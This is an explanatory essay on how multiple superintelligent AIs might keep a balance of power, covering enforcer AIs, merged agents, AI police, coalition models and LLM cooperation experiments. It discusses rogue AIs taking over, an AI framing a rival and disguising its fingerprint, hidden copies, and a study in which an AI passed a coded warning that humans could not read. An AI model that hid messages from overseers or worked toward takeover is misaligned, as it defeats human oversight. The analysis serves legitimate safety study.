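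Each side would then have to confirm that the new chips could not run any other AI, that nobody had tampered with them, and that its rival was installing as many as it claimed. This might be slow and disruptive. In the sequel, the three AIs expect to need almost a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, inspectors enforce the treaty with crude measures that they can check in person. They shut down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can use them to train new models. Later, tamper-resistant devices fitted to the servers let auditors confirm that nobody is training new models, so the limits on connections between chips can be lifted.

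Intelligence agencies in the sequel hope to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the world total. In the first months, only 10% of the total is still running legally, so the hidden share could be half as large as the legal one. The hidden chips could also keep their high-speed cables, so the largest cheat might be better equipped to train a new AI than anyone who obeyed the treaty. The sequel's main author thinks such a deal could plausibly collapse, and says the checks work in his story only because people had invested in them beforehand.

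A treaty that nobody can override also has to be right the first time. If Consensus-1 resists retraining, the AIs cannot correct a mistake in its goals, and they may not be able to change a rule that no longer suits any of them. They could allow amendments that all parties approve, but Consensus-1 would then need to distinguish real consent from consent that one AI obtained by hacking or threatening another.

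The two scenarios come from the same group of forecasters, so their agreement is weak evidence that AIs would build such an enforcer. The sequel's main author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He does not know whether the problems came from a lack of imagination or from a real feature of the world.

### Merging into one AI

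Two AIs could do without an enforcer by replacing themselves with a merged agent. Some writers call this a value handshake. The obvious method is to give each AI's utility function a weight, perhaps based on how strong the AI was before the merger, and build an agent that maximises the weighted sum. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of one unit for the first AI counts as much as 2⅓ units for the second.

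Fixed weights work well if both parties have the same beliefs, but they generally fail if the parties disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows this with an example. Alice and Bob share a robot that will soon find a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse.

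Both would like to bet on the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 they would get from half. But no robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan:

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
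| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Shifts with the colour | Gives the cake to whoever predicted the colour | 27 | 27 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions, but no mixture of them gives both people 27.

Critch's theorem describes every policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for both parties by their own lights. At each step, such a policy maximises

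w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ is the first party's starting weight, P₁ is the probability it originally gave to everything the agent has since observed, and E₁ is the utility it would now expect from an action. The other three terms are the same quantities for the second party. The agent therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and gives more weight to whichever party predicted events better.

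Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights, and the first gives some event a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. If the event happens, the first AI's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the event does not happen, the new weights are 0.1 and 0.9 instead. The arithmetic is the same as for updating a belief, but these weights determine how much the merged agent serves each AI's goals.

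Small disagreements about probabilities can greatly change the AIs' weights if they last. Suppose the first AI always gives a certain kind of event a 60% chance and the second always gives it 50%. If 120 out of 200 such events happen, the first AI's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.98. The second AI could keep its weight from falling further by learning from past outcomes, because the weights stop changing once both AIs predict equally well.

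An AI might agree to such terms because it expects to win the bets, but the loser will regret them, just as Bob will when the cake looks red and Alice gets all of it. If the losing AI no longer exists, it can't object, but if it has kept a secret copy of itself, that copy now has a good reason to fight. The two sides would therefore have to verify that the originals are gone. They would also have to verify the merged agent's goals, as they would with Consensus-1.

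It is uncertain whether two superintelligences would still disagree after sharing what they knew. Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change its mind. If one party has seen evidence that the other has not, it might offer that evidence in return for a larger weight. If all their disagreements disappeared, fixed weights would be enough.

Critch's theorem also leaves most of the bargaining problem unsolved. Even an agent that serves only one party is Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to agree on the starting weights. Each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, or how much the agent's decisions affect it. Critch warns that others could copy or simulate the merged agent, so a poorly chosen policy could leave it open to extortion.

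### Is a merged agent still a plural order?

A merged agent that follows Critch's rule resembles a coalition government more than a single mind, because it keeps two sets of goals and beliefs, and the balance of power between them can change. It might preserve some of the protection that Turchin and Denkenberger hoped to get from diversity. If only one of the original AIs cared about humans, the merged agent would still give human interests some weight, though a few bad predictions based on that AI's beliefs could reduce that weight to almost nothing.

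A merged agent is not multipolar, even if the weights it gives to the two sets of goals shift, because neither set has an agent of its own to defend it. In a treaty between separate AIs, a member can complain, ask for new terms or withdraw. The parts of a merged agent can do none of this, and an error in how the builders combined them affects everything the agent does.

Consensus-1 can fit either description. In the ending where the American company keeps racing, Consensus-1 replaces the American AI and its Chinese counterpart and serves the interests of both, so it is a merged agent. In the sequel, it acts as an arbiter while the AIs that built it pursue their own goals in their own parts of space, so the arrangement is a multipolar singleton with a very powerful court.

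The sequel also contains a looser kind of merger. When Agent-4 first joins forces with the Chinese AI, Deep-1, hundreds of thousands of copies of both work side by side at every stage of the Chinese company's research. Each AI keeps its own goals, and they cooperate because neither can seize power alone, so neither has to prove its intentions. The arrangement lasts only as long as each needs the other, which they cannot count on if either can improve itself.

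### The state of verification in 2025 and 2026

The best-developed proposals for verification are for agreements between states to slow down AI, and they mostly deal with chips and companies rather than an AI's goals. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty, would gather AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and check what they were doing. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that America and China could already make a deal hard to cheat on, without futuristic technology, if each gave auditors comprehensive access to its major AI companies.

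Some people in the industry think the existing tools are inadequate. Choussat and Khoja report that in July 2026 over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Kokotajlo's team has also turned to agreements that states could make before superintelligence exists. According to Rodriguez and Cox, in the team's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, America and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

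Audits of companies would be a poor model for verifying treaties between AIs. A company needs the help of many employees to break an agreement, and any of them might talk to an auditor, whereas an AI may need only copies of itself. Inspecting chips would work better, because even a superintelligence needs hardware to run on. But it might learn to do more with fewer chips, which would make a small hidden stock more dangerous.

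There is also no dependable way yet to tell from outside which AI a data centre is running. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, inspectors search data centres for a "fingerprint" that identifies Agent-4, even though Agent-4 would try to disguise it. AI Futures Project marks this as highly uncertain. Without such a method, inspectors would need to monitor everything the computers did.

AIs could therefore agree to limit their capabilities long before they could prove what they want. Such limits might be enough for the declining AI in the four-period example. If it could count its rival's chips and confirm that the number was not growing too quickly, it would have less reason to attack at once, even if it knew nothing about its rival's intentions.

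## What would stop one AI or a coalition from taking over?

If an AI in a multipolar singleton counted a rival's chips and found too many, it could call on the AI police, which Turchin and Denkenberger compare to the immune system. The human body's roughly 30 trillion cells defend it at several levels against any cell that starts to multiply without limit. Similarly, the AIs would together stop any one of them from growing without limit.

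Turchin and Denkenberger's argument depends on what they call an intelligence overhang. Together, the AIs would be much more intelligent than any rogue, so they could work out how to stop it. They would watch one another constantly. They would also use up the easiest ways of gaining power, such as buying spare hardware, which would slow a rogue down. If a member broke away to improve itself, Turchin and Denkenberger expect the others would stay ahead for some time, "probably enough to stop the rogue AI".

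In *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system*, Nouri (2025) makes a more modest proposal for the present. The United States should build AI that actively fights malicious uses of AI, he argues, because export controls and ethical pledges are not enough alone. One government would command that system, whereas AI police would have no government above them and their members would have different final goals. The immune system is a weak analogy for a police force with such different goals, because the body's cells carry almost identical genes and so there is little conflict between them.

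### Catching a rogue in time

To stop a rogue AI, the police would have to notice that something was wrong, work out which AI was responsible, agree to act, and then defeat it.

An AI planning a takeover can reveal itself by becoming secretive. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that German scientists stopped publishing articles about uranium in 1939, which hinted that they were working on a bomb. If AIs normally shared their research, one that stopped would attract attention. But a cleverer AI would keep publishing and withhold only its best results.

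Several AIs could conspire even while humans monitor their messages. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on cooperation between humans and AIs, describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues. They gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers could not interpret the remark, but a second AI recognized it as a warning and changed its investment advice.

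A police force that watches many AIs will accuse some innocent ones. Suppose 1,000 AIs, one of them rogue, take a test that catches 99% of rogues and wrongly flags 1% of innocent AIs. The test will flag about ten innocent AIs, so a flagged AI has only about a 9% chance of being guilty. Police who destroyed every flagged AI would do far more damage than the rogue had done so far. Testing the flagged AIs again helps only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first.

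A rogue can exploit this by leaving false evidence. It might attack from computers it has stolen from another member, as Agent-4 cast suspicion on Elara-3 in the sequel to *AI 2027*. If the police then attack the wrong AI, they remove one of the rogue's rivals.

Agreeing to act is difficult because the police must be able to enter a member's territory. Turchin and Denkenberger note that international law would treat an American AI preventing the creation of an AI in China as an act of war. The AIs could authorise such raids in advance, but they would have to decide who could order one. Requiring every member to agree would let a rogue veto its own arrest, while letting any member order a raid alone would allow a rogue to use the police against its enemies.

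Even a quick response would come too late for some crimes. Turchin and Denkenberger mention that a dangerous AI could kill everybody from a single place by building a very large cobalt bomb or a biological virus. They think many AIs could probably control one another well enough to prevent such acts or contain the results. To do this, the police would have to monitor workshops and laboratories as well as data centres.

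### Would the members turn on one another?

Beating a strong rogue takes a coalition, and its members may attack one another once the rogue is gone. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, nobody can make a binding promise. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and under majority rule any group with more than half of the total can remove everyone else. The survivors then share the resources, and each does better the larger its share of their total power. A coalition is stable if no smaller group inside it could remove the others and itself be stable.

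Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger partner would then have more than half of the remaining power and could remove the weaker one. For example, if the AIs with powers of 3 and 4 removed the AI with 5, the AI with 4 could then remove the AI with 3. The weaker partner in any pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three survive.

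This peace depends on the balance of power:

| Powers of the AIs | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Nobody attacks, because the weaker of any two attackers would be next |
| 3, 4, 8 | The AI with 8 outweighs the other two together and takes everything |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The three smaller AIs, with 12 between them, remove the largest and then live in peace |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | The three smaller AIs, with 9 between them, remove the AI with 5 |

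The third case is what supporters of AI police hope for. The AIs with 3, 4 and 5 can safely combine against the one with 10 because they know their coalition will be stable afterwards.

The last case is more worrying. The original three AIs were at peace until a newcomer with a power of only 2 arrived. If the AI with 3 joins the newcomer and the AI with 4, its share of the total power rises from a quarter to a third, and the share of the AI with 4 rises from a third to four ninths. A multipolar singleton is supposed to stop newcomers from taking over, but here two of its members gain by letting the newcomer in and removing the strongest member.

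In the model, only certain numbers of almost equally powerful AIs can coexist under majority rule: 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Adding one more AI can therefore make a stable order unstable. Four AIs are unstable because three of them can remove the fourth and then trust one another. Seven are stable because a majority would need at least four members, and a group of four, five or six would shrink to three. Ten would shrink to seven.

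Real AIs would probably be more cautious than this, because the model assumes that attacks always succeed and use up no resources, and that nobody gains power from a victory. Suppose the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 units defeat the one with 10 and divide up its computers. If the AI with 5 seizes more than 6 of the 10 units, it will have more than 11, the other two combined will have less than 11, and it can take everything. So the three would need to agree on how to divide the computers before they attack.

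How binding promises would change the results depends on who makes them. If the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 could all bind themselves to defend one another, a newcomer could not tempt any of them to switch sides. But if only 3 and 4 could make a binding deal, they could remove 5 and share what it owned. The tools that let AIs make a binding treaty, such as a jointly built enforcer or merging, would also let conspirators trust each other, so the treaty that includes everyone needs to come before any smaller group makes a binding deal of its own.

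### Can a coalition keep up with a growing leader?

Suppose the strongest of the three AIs grows from 5 to 6. The other two still have 7 between them and can see that they may soon be too weak to stop it. But if they remove it, the AI with 4 can then remove the AI with 3. The weakest AI loses either way, so it has no reason to help, and the same distrust that kept the peace now keeps the two from acting together to enforce it.

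The police could solve this by shrinking the strongest AI instead of destroying it. If 3 and 4 confiscate just enough chips to bring it back to 5, all three are as safe as before. AI police should therefore have a range of penalties, such as confiscating hardware or cutting off electricity, and use them early. A force that could only destroy its targets might never find enough members willing to act.

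With more than three AIs, a leader has more potential enemies, and it may be able to beat any one of them but not several at once. In strategy games with many human players, the others tend to combine against whoever pulls ahead, since they know the leader would otherwise defeat them one by one. AIs should understand this at least as well, and they could negotiate an alliance much faster than the kings and ministers who formed coalitions against Europe's strongest state. The result might be a long balance of power, perhaps between two blocs of nearly equal strength.

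A coalition takes time to form, however, and a leader that grows quickly may not allow it enough. In the case of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three smaller AIs have a combined advantage of only 20%. How long this lasts depends on how quickly the leader's power grows relative to theirs:

| Leader's relative power doubles every | Time until it outweighs the other three |
|---|---|
| Year | About 3 months |
| Month | About 8 days |
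| Week | Less than 2 days |

The three would have eight days to detect the danger, agree on what to do and defeat the leader. That might be plenty of time for superintelligences to negotiate, but the police may also have to move machines or cut off power stations, and greater intelligence would speed up this physical work less. If growth is this fast, the members would need automatic limits that took effect well before any AI came close to outweighing the others.

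### Would larger AIs grow faster?

A leader would be easier to contain if its growth slowed as it got larger, as happens with human companies. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, points out that many industries favour large companies, for instance because a big producer can spread its fixed costs over more sales. But the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people, because workers and managers have their own aims, hide information from one another and need supervision. Past a certain size, these costs outweigh the advantages and the company stops growing.

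Dai argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would remove most of these costs. If copies of one AI did all the work and had the same goals, they could ask one another for information and get honest answers. A company that used them could grow far larger than any today. Considering only efficiency, Dai sees no reason why one AI should not run the entire economy. Some countries might put all their productive resources under a single AI and outcompete countries that refused to.

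A balance of power can collapse if larger AIs grow even slightly faster than smaller ones. Suppose that three AIs start with 3, 4 and 5 units of power and grow by 6%, 8% and 10% a month, respectively. For 13 months, the smaller two together outweigh the largest. In month 14, the largest has about 19.0 units and the other two have about 18.5 combined. If all three grew at the same rate, the smaller two together would always outweigh the largest.

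In the comments on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah finds the argument compelling for human-level AIs that serve particular people, but he raises several objections. Copies with identical goals would still have to explain complicated plans to one another. Laws already prevent companies from gaining too much power, and he sees no strong reason to expect this to stop. He also doubts that countries compete in the way the argument requires, because a less efficient country doesn't disappear.

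Dai replies that inefficient countries would survive but would have less and less bargaining power, and therefore little influence on the future of the universe. To deal with complicated plans, a giant company could let its divisions run themselves and look only for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah comes to agree that conflicting aims are a bigger obstacle than the other costs. Dai is still somewhat unsure, because Hanson has said that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

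Dai also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's warning about uploaded minds. If an economy of such minds doubled every few weeks, a nation with a major growth advantage could quickly become much stronger than all the others. It might then disarm them, or the others might drop their own restrictions to avoid falling behind.

A multipolar singleton would therefore need more than a ban on attacks. An AI could gain more than half of all power without breaking any rule, by making better products than everyone else. To prevent this, the members would have to limit its share of the world's computers or energy. If Dai is right, such limits would reduce total output, so each member would have to value its own safety more than the lost output. Every member would also have to accept the limits, because any exempt member would grow faster.

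### Attack and defence

So far, the larger side always wins. In practice, the outcome also depends on whether it is cheaper to attack or to defend. Return to the AIs with 3, 4, 5 and 10, and suppose that the three smaller ones act together. An attacker wins if its power exceeds that of the defender multiplied by some number, which is below 1 if attacking is easier and above 1 if defending is easier:

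| Power an attacker needs | Can the AI with 10 defeat the other three? | Can the other three defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the defender's | Yes | Yes |
| More than the defender's | No | Yes |
| More than twice the defender's | No | No |

If attacking is easy, whoever strikes first wins, so even a peaceful AI has a reason to attack first. Foresight Institute calls this first-strike instability. Even a false rumour of a breakthrough could start a war.

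In such a world, having more AIs makes an attack more likely. If each of 100 AIs has a 1% chance of launching an attack in a given year, and these chances are independent, the probability of at least one attack that year is 63%. Police who could only punish attackers afterwards would be of little use.

If defending is easy, many AIs can live side by side even if some are hostile. Turchin and Denkenberger list better defensive than offensive capabilities as one way several AIs could coexist. But a strong defence also protects a rogue from the police. In the last row of the table, nobody can stop the AI with 10 from growing behind its defences, and once it has more than 24, it can defeat the other three. So easy defence prevents a takeover only if no member can grow much faster than the others, or if the police can limit a member's growth without invading it, for example by refusing to sell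 it chips.

A shared police force would work best if attacking were hard for a single AI but not for a large coalition. Disarmament could help create these conditions. Members might keep enough weapons to hold out against any one neighbour for a month, while only the shared force had weapons that could break through such defences. Members would then depend heavily on whoever controlled that force.

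### AIs that are less separate than they look

The coalition model assumes that each AI decides for itself. This may be wrong if many of them are copies of the same original. *AGIs as collectives* argues that anyone who trains a capable AI will have strong incentives to copy it many times, because the copies can do more work. It would also be efficient to let the copies share what they learn. The essay suggests that it may then be useful to think of the entire collective as one AI. Similarly, humans became a danger to chimpanzees because millions of humans learned from one another, not because any single human was clever enough to take over the world.

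AIs with different owners might still act as a coalition if they were built from the same base model, a trained network that developers adapt for different purposes. Suppose twelve equally powerful AIs belong to twelve different owners, and seven of them share a base model. If those seven ever acted together, they would have a majority. They might do so because their owners failed to remove a goal that the base model already had, or because somebody gave it a secret loyalty during training.

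Shared origins can also weaken the police without any conspiracy. Suppose ten AIs inspect a dangerous suspect, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it in about one case out of ten million. If all ten have the same blind spot, they will miss it in one case out of five. If the ten come from three unrelated base models, and inspectors built on the same model share a blind spot, all ten will miss it in about one case out of 125. The number of different models therefore matters much more for catching a rogue than the number of inspectors.

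AIs with the same base model can also share security flaws, so a rogue that finds a way into one may be able to use it against all of them. If most of the police share that model, they could lose most of their members in a single attack.

AIs with different models and different goals may depend on the same suppliers. Turchin and Denkenberger put the number of chip factories in the world at around 200, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. An AI that controlled those companies' factories could decide how fast each of the others grew. Whoever ran a company that rented computers to AIs would have similar power over them. So to judge whether an order is really multipolar, the police would have to trace who owns each AI, who trained it, and who supplies its chips and electricity.

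### Who would pay for the police?

Fighting a rogue takes a lot of resources, and an AI that stays out of the fight is as safe as those that take part. But in the case of 3, 4, 5 and 10, each of the three smaller AIs knows that the coalition will fail without it, because even the strongest pair has only 9 against the rogue's 10.

Adding an AI with a power of 7 makes the police stronger, but no member is indispensable any more. The AIs with 3, 4 and 5 can defeat the largest together, and so can the AIs with 4 and 7, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. An AI may even gain power by staying out. If the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 win but lose half of their strength in the fighting, they have 6 left between them, and the AI with 7 that stayed out can take everything. If the three foresee this, they will not fight.

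Turchin and Denkenberger see a similar problem in research sharing, where some AIs could use what others publish and reveal nothing themselves. One remedy is to collect contributions before there is any danger. Members could each give the police a fixed share of their computers, with the strongest contributing most. They could refuse to trade with, or to defend, any member that did not contribute, much as the followers of Bostrom's moral code favour one another over outsiders. But refusing to defend a member is risky, because a rogue that conquered it would gain its resources and become more dangerous to everyone.

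### Who would control the police?

A standing force does not have to wait for volunteers, but it could take over the world itself. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, opens with James Madison's account of the same problem in human government. A government must first be able to control the governed, and then something must "oblige it to control itself". The immune system has this weakness too, because the cells that produce it can become cancerous, as in leukaemia.

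A police force would have to be stronger than any single member but weaker than all of them together. This is easier with many small members than with a few large ones. Suppose there are 100 AIs with a power of 1 each and a police force with a power of 5. The force can defeat any one member, or a group of four, but it would need the help of 48 members to take over. If there are only three AIs, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, a force strong enough to be sure of defeating any one of them might need a power of 7. It could then take over with the help of any single member.

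Foresight Institute recommends copying the United States Constitution, which gives each official as little power as the job requires and sets institutions against one another. In an AI police force, one group of AIs might gather evidence, another might authorise a raid, and a third might carry it out, with each watching the others. Foresight Institute accepts that this makes government slower and less efficient, but considers the loss worthwhile because it reduces more serious risks. It also thinks that members have an interest in upholding the rules only while each is small compared with the rest of the world. A member nearly as large as all the others combined may lose that interest.

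A divided police force may respond too slowly to a rogue, which could be fatal when the leader can outgrow a coalition in eight days. But a force that can respond within minutes, without asking anyone, is more dangerous to its own members. One compromise is to let the police act very quickly when the action is easy to undo, such as disconnecting a data centre for a day, and to require wider agreement for anything permanent. The members would still have to prevent the police from disconnecting all of them at once.

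Another approach is to limit the police's goals or abilities. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest at one point that AI police could be a net of narrow AIs, which are good at particular tasks such as surveillance but lack general intelligence. These might be less likely to seek power, but a superhuman rogue AI might easily fool them. The two authors also cite Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which starts pre-emptive wars to prevent others from arising, and a reactive one, which only limits other AIs' rapid takeoffs or makes them safe. Members would have less to fear from a reactive police force.

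Turchin and Denkenberger admit that an open network of AIs may gradually turn into an AI Nanny, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's term for a powerful but limited AI that watches over the whole planet. The Nanny might consist of many separate nodes, but if the members could no longer overrule it, the order would have become unipolar without a war or a coup. Each step might seem sensible, since every new threat would give the members a reason to hand over a little more power.

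### Could a multipolar world unify later?

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a world with many powers after advanced AI arrives could still become a singleton later. This would continue a long historical trend towards ever larger political units.

A second transition could upset a peaceful order. The first advanced minds might be uploaded humans, evenly matched and at peace, until one group invents a much more capable artificial mind and gains a decisive advantage. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss this risk for superintelligences that have humans as their parts. A more powerful AI might arise inside such a system and no longer need the humans. They conclude that any such system must have AI police to prevent this. The police would have to watch for inventions that nobody had yet imagined, long after the first takeoff.

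Bostrom also considers superorganisms, groups of copied minds that care about the group rather than themselves. They would have the advantages of scale that Dai describes. Dai expects groups of AIs to grow larger than groups of uploaded people. To do every job well, a group of uploads would need to copy many people with different values. Copies of an AI could specialise in different jobs and would probably still have the same goals.

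The remaining route is a treaty. The powers might unite voluntarily to avoid the waste of wars and arms races. If each kept its own final goals and its own voice in decisions, they would have formed a multipolar singleton, which either of the other two routes would end.

A takeover would probably be permanent, so a balance of power has to keep preventing one. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, the order has only an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million, far below the risk of collapse for any human institution.

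The order could still last if the risk kept falling. If the chance of a takeover were 20% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the order would have about a 65% chance of lasting forever. The risk might fall this way if the AIs ran out of major inventions, learned to verify one another's goals, and settled regions of space too far apart to attack. The risk would not fall if one AI kept growing faster than the others.

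## How do today's AI agents behave when they must cooperate?

Researchers can put today's AI agents into games where each agent gains by cheating but all of them lose if everyone cheats, though nobody can yet observe whether superhuman AIs would form a police force or disagree over one. In most of these experiments, an agent is a language model that a computer program asks each turn to choose an action. The program describes the rules and the situation in a text called a prompt.

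Many experiments use groups made up of copies of one model. These can show whether the model can cooperate at all, but a multipolar singleton needs cooperation between AIs with different final goals. Groups that mix models from different developers come closer to this, although models trained differently may still have similar goals.

### Sharing a resource that can run out

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in two games for five agents. In the harvest game, the agents pick apples in an orchard. A picked apple grows back only while there are others nearby, and it grows back faster the more there are, so agents that strip the trees soon have nothing to pick. In the cleaning game, apples grow only if the river is clean enough, but an agent earns nothing for cleaning it. The agents had to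 discover some of the rules as they played and could not talk to one another. Five copies of each model played together as a team, for three episodes of each game with five trials per episode.

No team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than the other models because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to grow back. But its orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents decided that restraint was not worthwhile, because they expected the other agents, which were copies of the same model, to strip the trees anyway.

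Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, even though two of the other models almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In the orchard, Claude soon noted that the apples it left alone "mostly go to others", and it stopped waiting. The mixed team stripped the trees as quickly as the weaker teams had.

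A single cooperative agent could therefore supply a public good but could not protect a shared resource. Similarly, one generous AI might pay for most of the AI police by itself but could not stop an arms race, because others could buy the chips it chose not to buy. However, three episodes per game are a small sample, and the agents could not make deals because they had no way to talk to each other.

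The agents could talk in GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 and several later experiments have extended. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The lake stays full if each agent takes 10 tons a month, but it is empty in the third month if each tries to take 12. The agents succeed if the fish last for 12 months.

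In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment, with three runs per setting. They confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery. Smaller models failed unless the prompt reminded them what would happen if everyone took too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the original experiment's failures to an inability to reason about long-term consequences. This explanation does not fit Claude Opus 5.5, which understood that the apples needed time to grow back but expected its rivals not to wait.

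Curvo and colleagues also tested groups of five agents that mixed a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weaker one, GPT-4o-mini. Either four or two of the five agents used the stronger model. They found the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave as it did, the opposite of what happened in the orchard. Two possible reasons are that the agents at the lake could talk and that each group had at least two agents using the restrained model.

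### Agents that write their own laws

Treaties between AIs would need members who could write rules and vote on them. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added this to the fishery. Agents proposed laws in the form of short programs, software tested each program on a copy of the game, and a majority vote put it into force. The software then enforced it automatically. Every agent needed seven units of fish per round, and one that ran out of savings starved. Rehm ran each version of the game 40 times, five times with each of eight models:

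| Supply of fish | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% of runs | 75% |
| Just enough | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

In the scarcest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units per round, exactly enough for four agents, while all five needed 35. The agents often proposed laws that would expel a member, but a law passed only 1.6% of the time when its preview named the agent to be expelled. They were also more willing to expel others than themselves. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own law 85% of the time when the law would expel another agent and 3% of the time when it would expel the agent that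 proposed it.

Rehm then put different forms of the same law to a vote. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Letting the voters read the law's full source code did not close the gap, although most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words. AIs that rely on reading one another's code would need to act more consistently on what they understand.

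Spare resources helped more than a single lawmaker did. When the community started with a treasury of 100 units, all five agents survived in 10 of the 40 runs (25%), mostly because they shared out the treasury instead of arguing over whom to expel. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate to only 15%.

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* gave agents much more freedom, letting them govern themselves for up to 15 days in five simulated worlds. Four worlds each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. According to Fortune (2026), only the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world kept order and its whole population. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two, but their world lasted only seven days. The mixed world had the most disagreement and debate.

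The Claude agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals. Agents that nearly always agree hardly need a way to resolve conflicts, so their peace is weak evidence of whether they could resolve one. Emergence AI says it ran each world several times with similar overall results, but the published figures come from one representative run of each.

### Repeated games

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports that in a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, humans cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several open-source language models cooperated more than 80% of the time. The agents knew that their partner would change, and the partners had no memory, so nobody could repay a favour, and cooperating this often would reward partners who cheat.

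*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. It paired six models in every combination across four games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the less capable GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. In single-round games, all of the newer models defected, usually every time. Only GPT-4o often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, which may explain part of the difference from Gao and Raffo's results.

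They then changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets nothing.

One change was to repeat the game, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, so that a match lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects in every later round, an agent that always cooperates can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. An agent that always defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, so it can expect 3 + 4 × 1 = 7.

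A contract can work even in a single round. Suppose a lone defector must pay its partner 2 points, which leaves the defector with 1 and the partner with 2. An agent then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever its partner does. In another variation, agents could let a mediator decide for them. A good mediator cooperates for both agents if both use it, and defects for the one that does if the other doesn't. The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

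On a scale where 0% is what the agents get if all of them defect and 100% is what they get if all of them cooperate, the average results were:

| Rules | All six models equally common | After successful models have spread |
|---|---|---|
| A single round | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with a record of each one's past moves | 32% | – |
| The same, with a record of the partners' partners too | 23% | – |
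| Repeated rounds with one partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination only three times, but the averages cover more than 50,000 decisions. When partners changed, the agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This is discouraging for a large society of AIs, because a partner's record should help an agent decide whom to trust.

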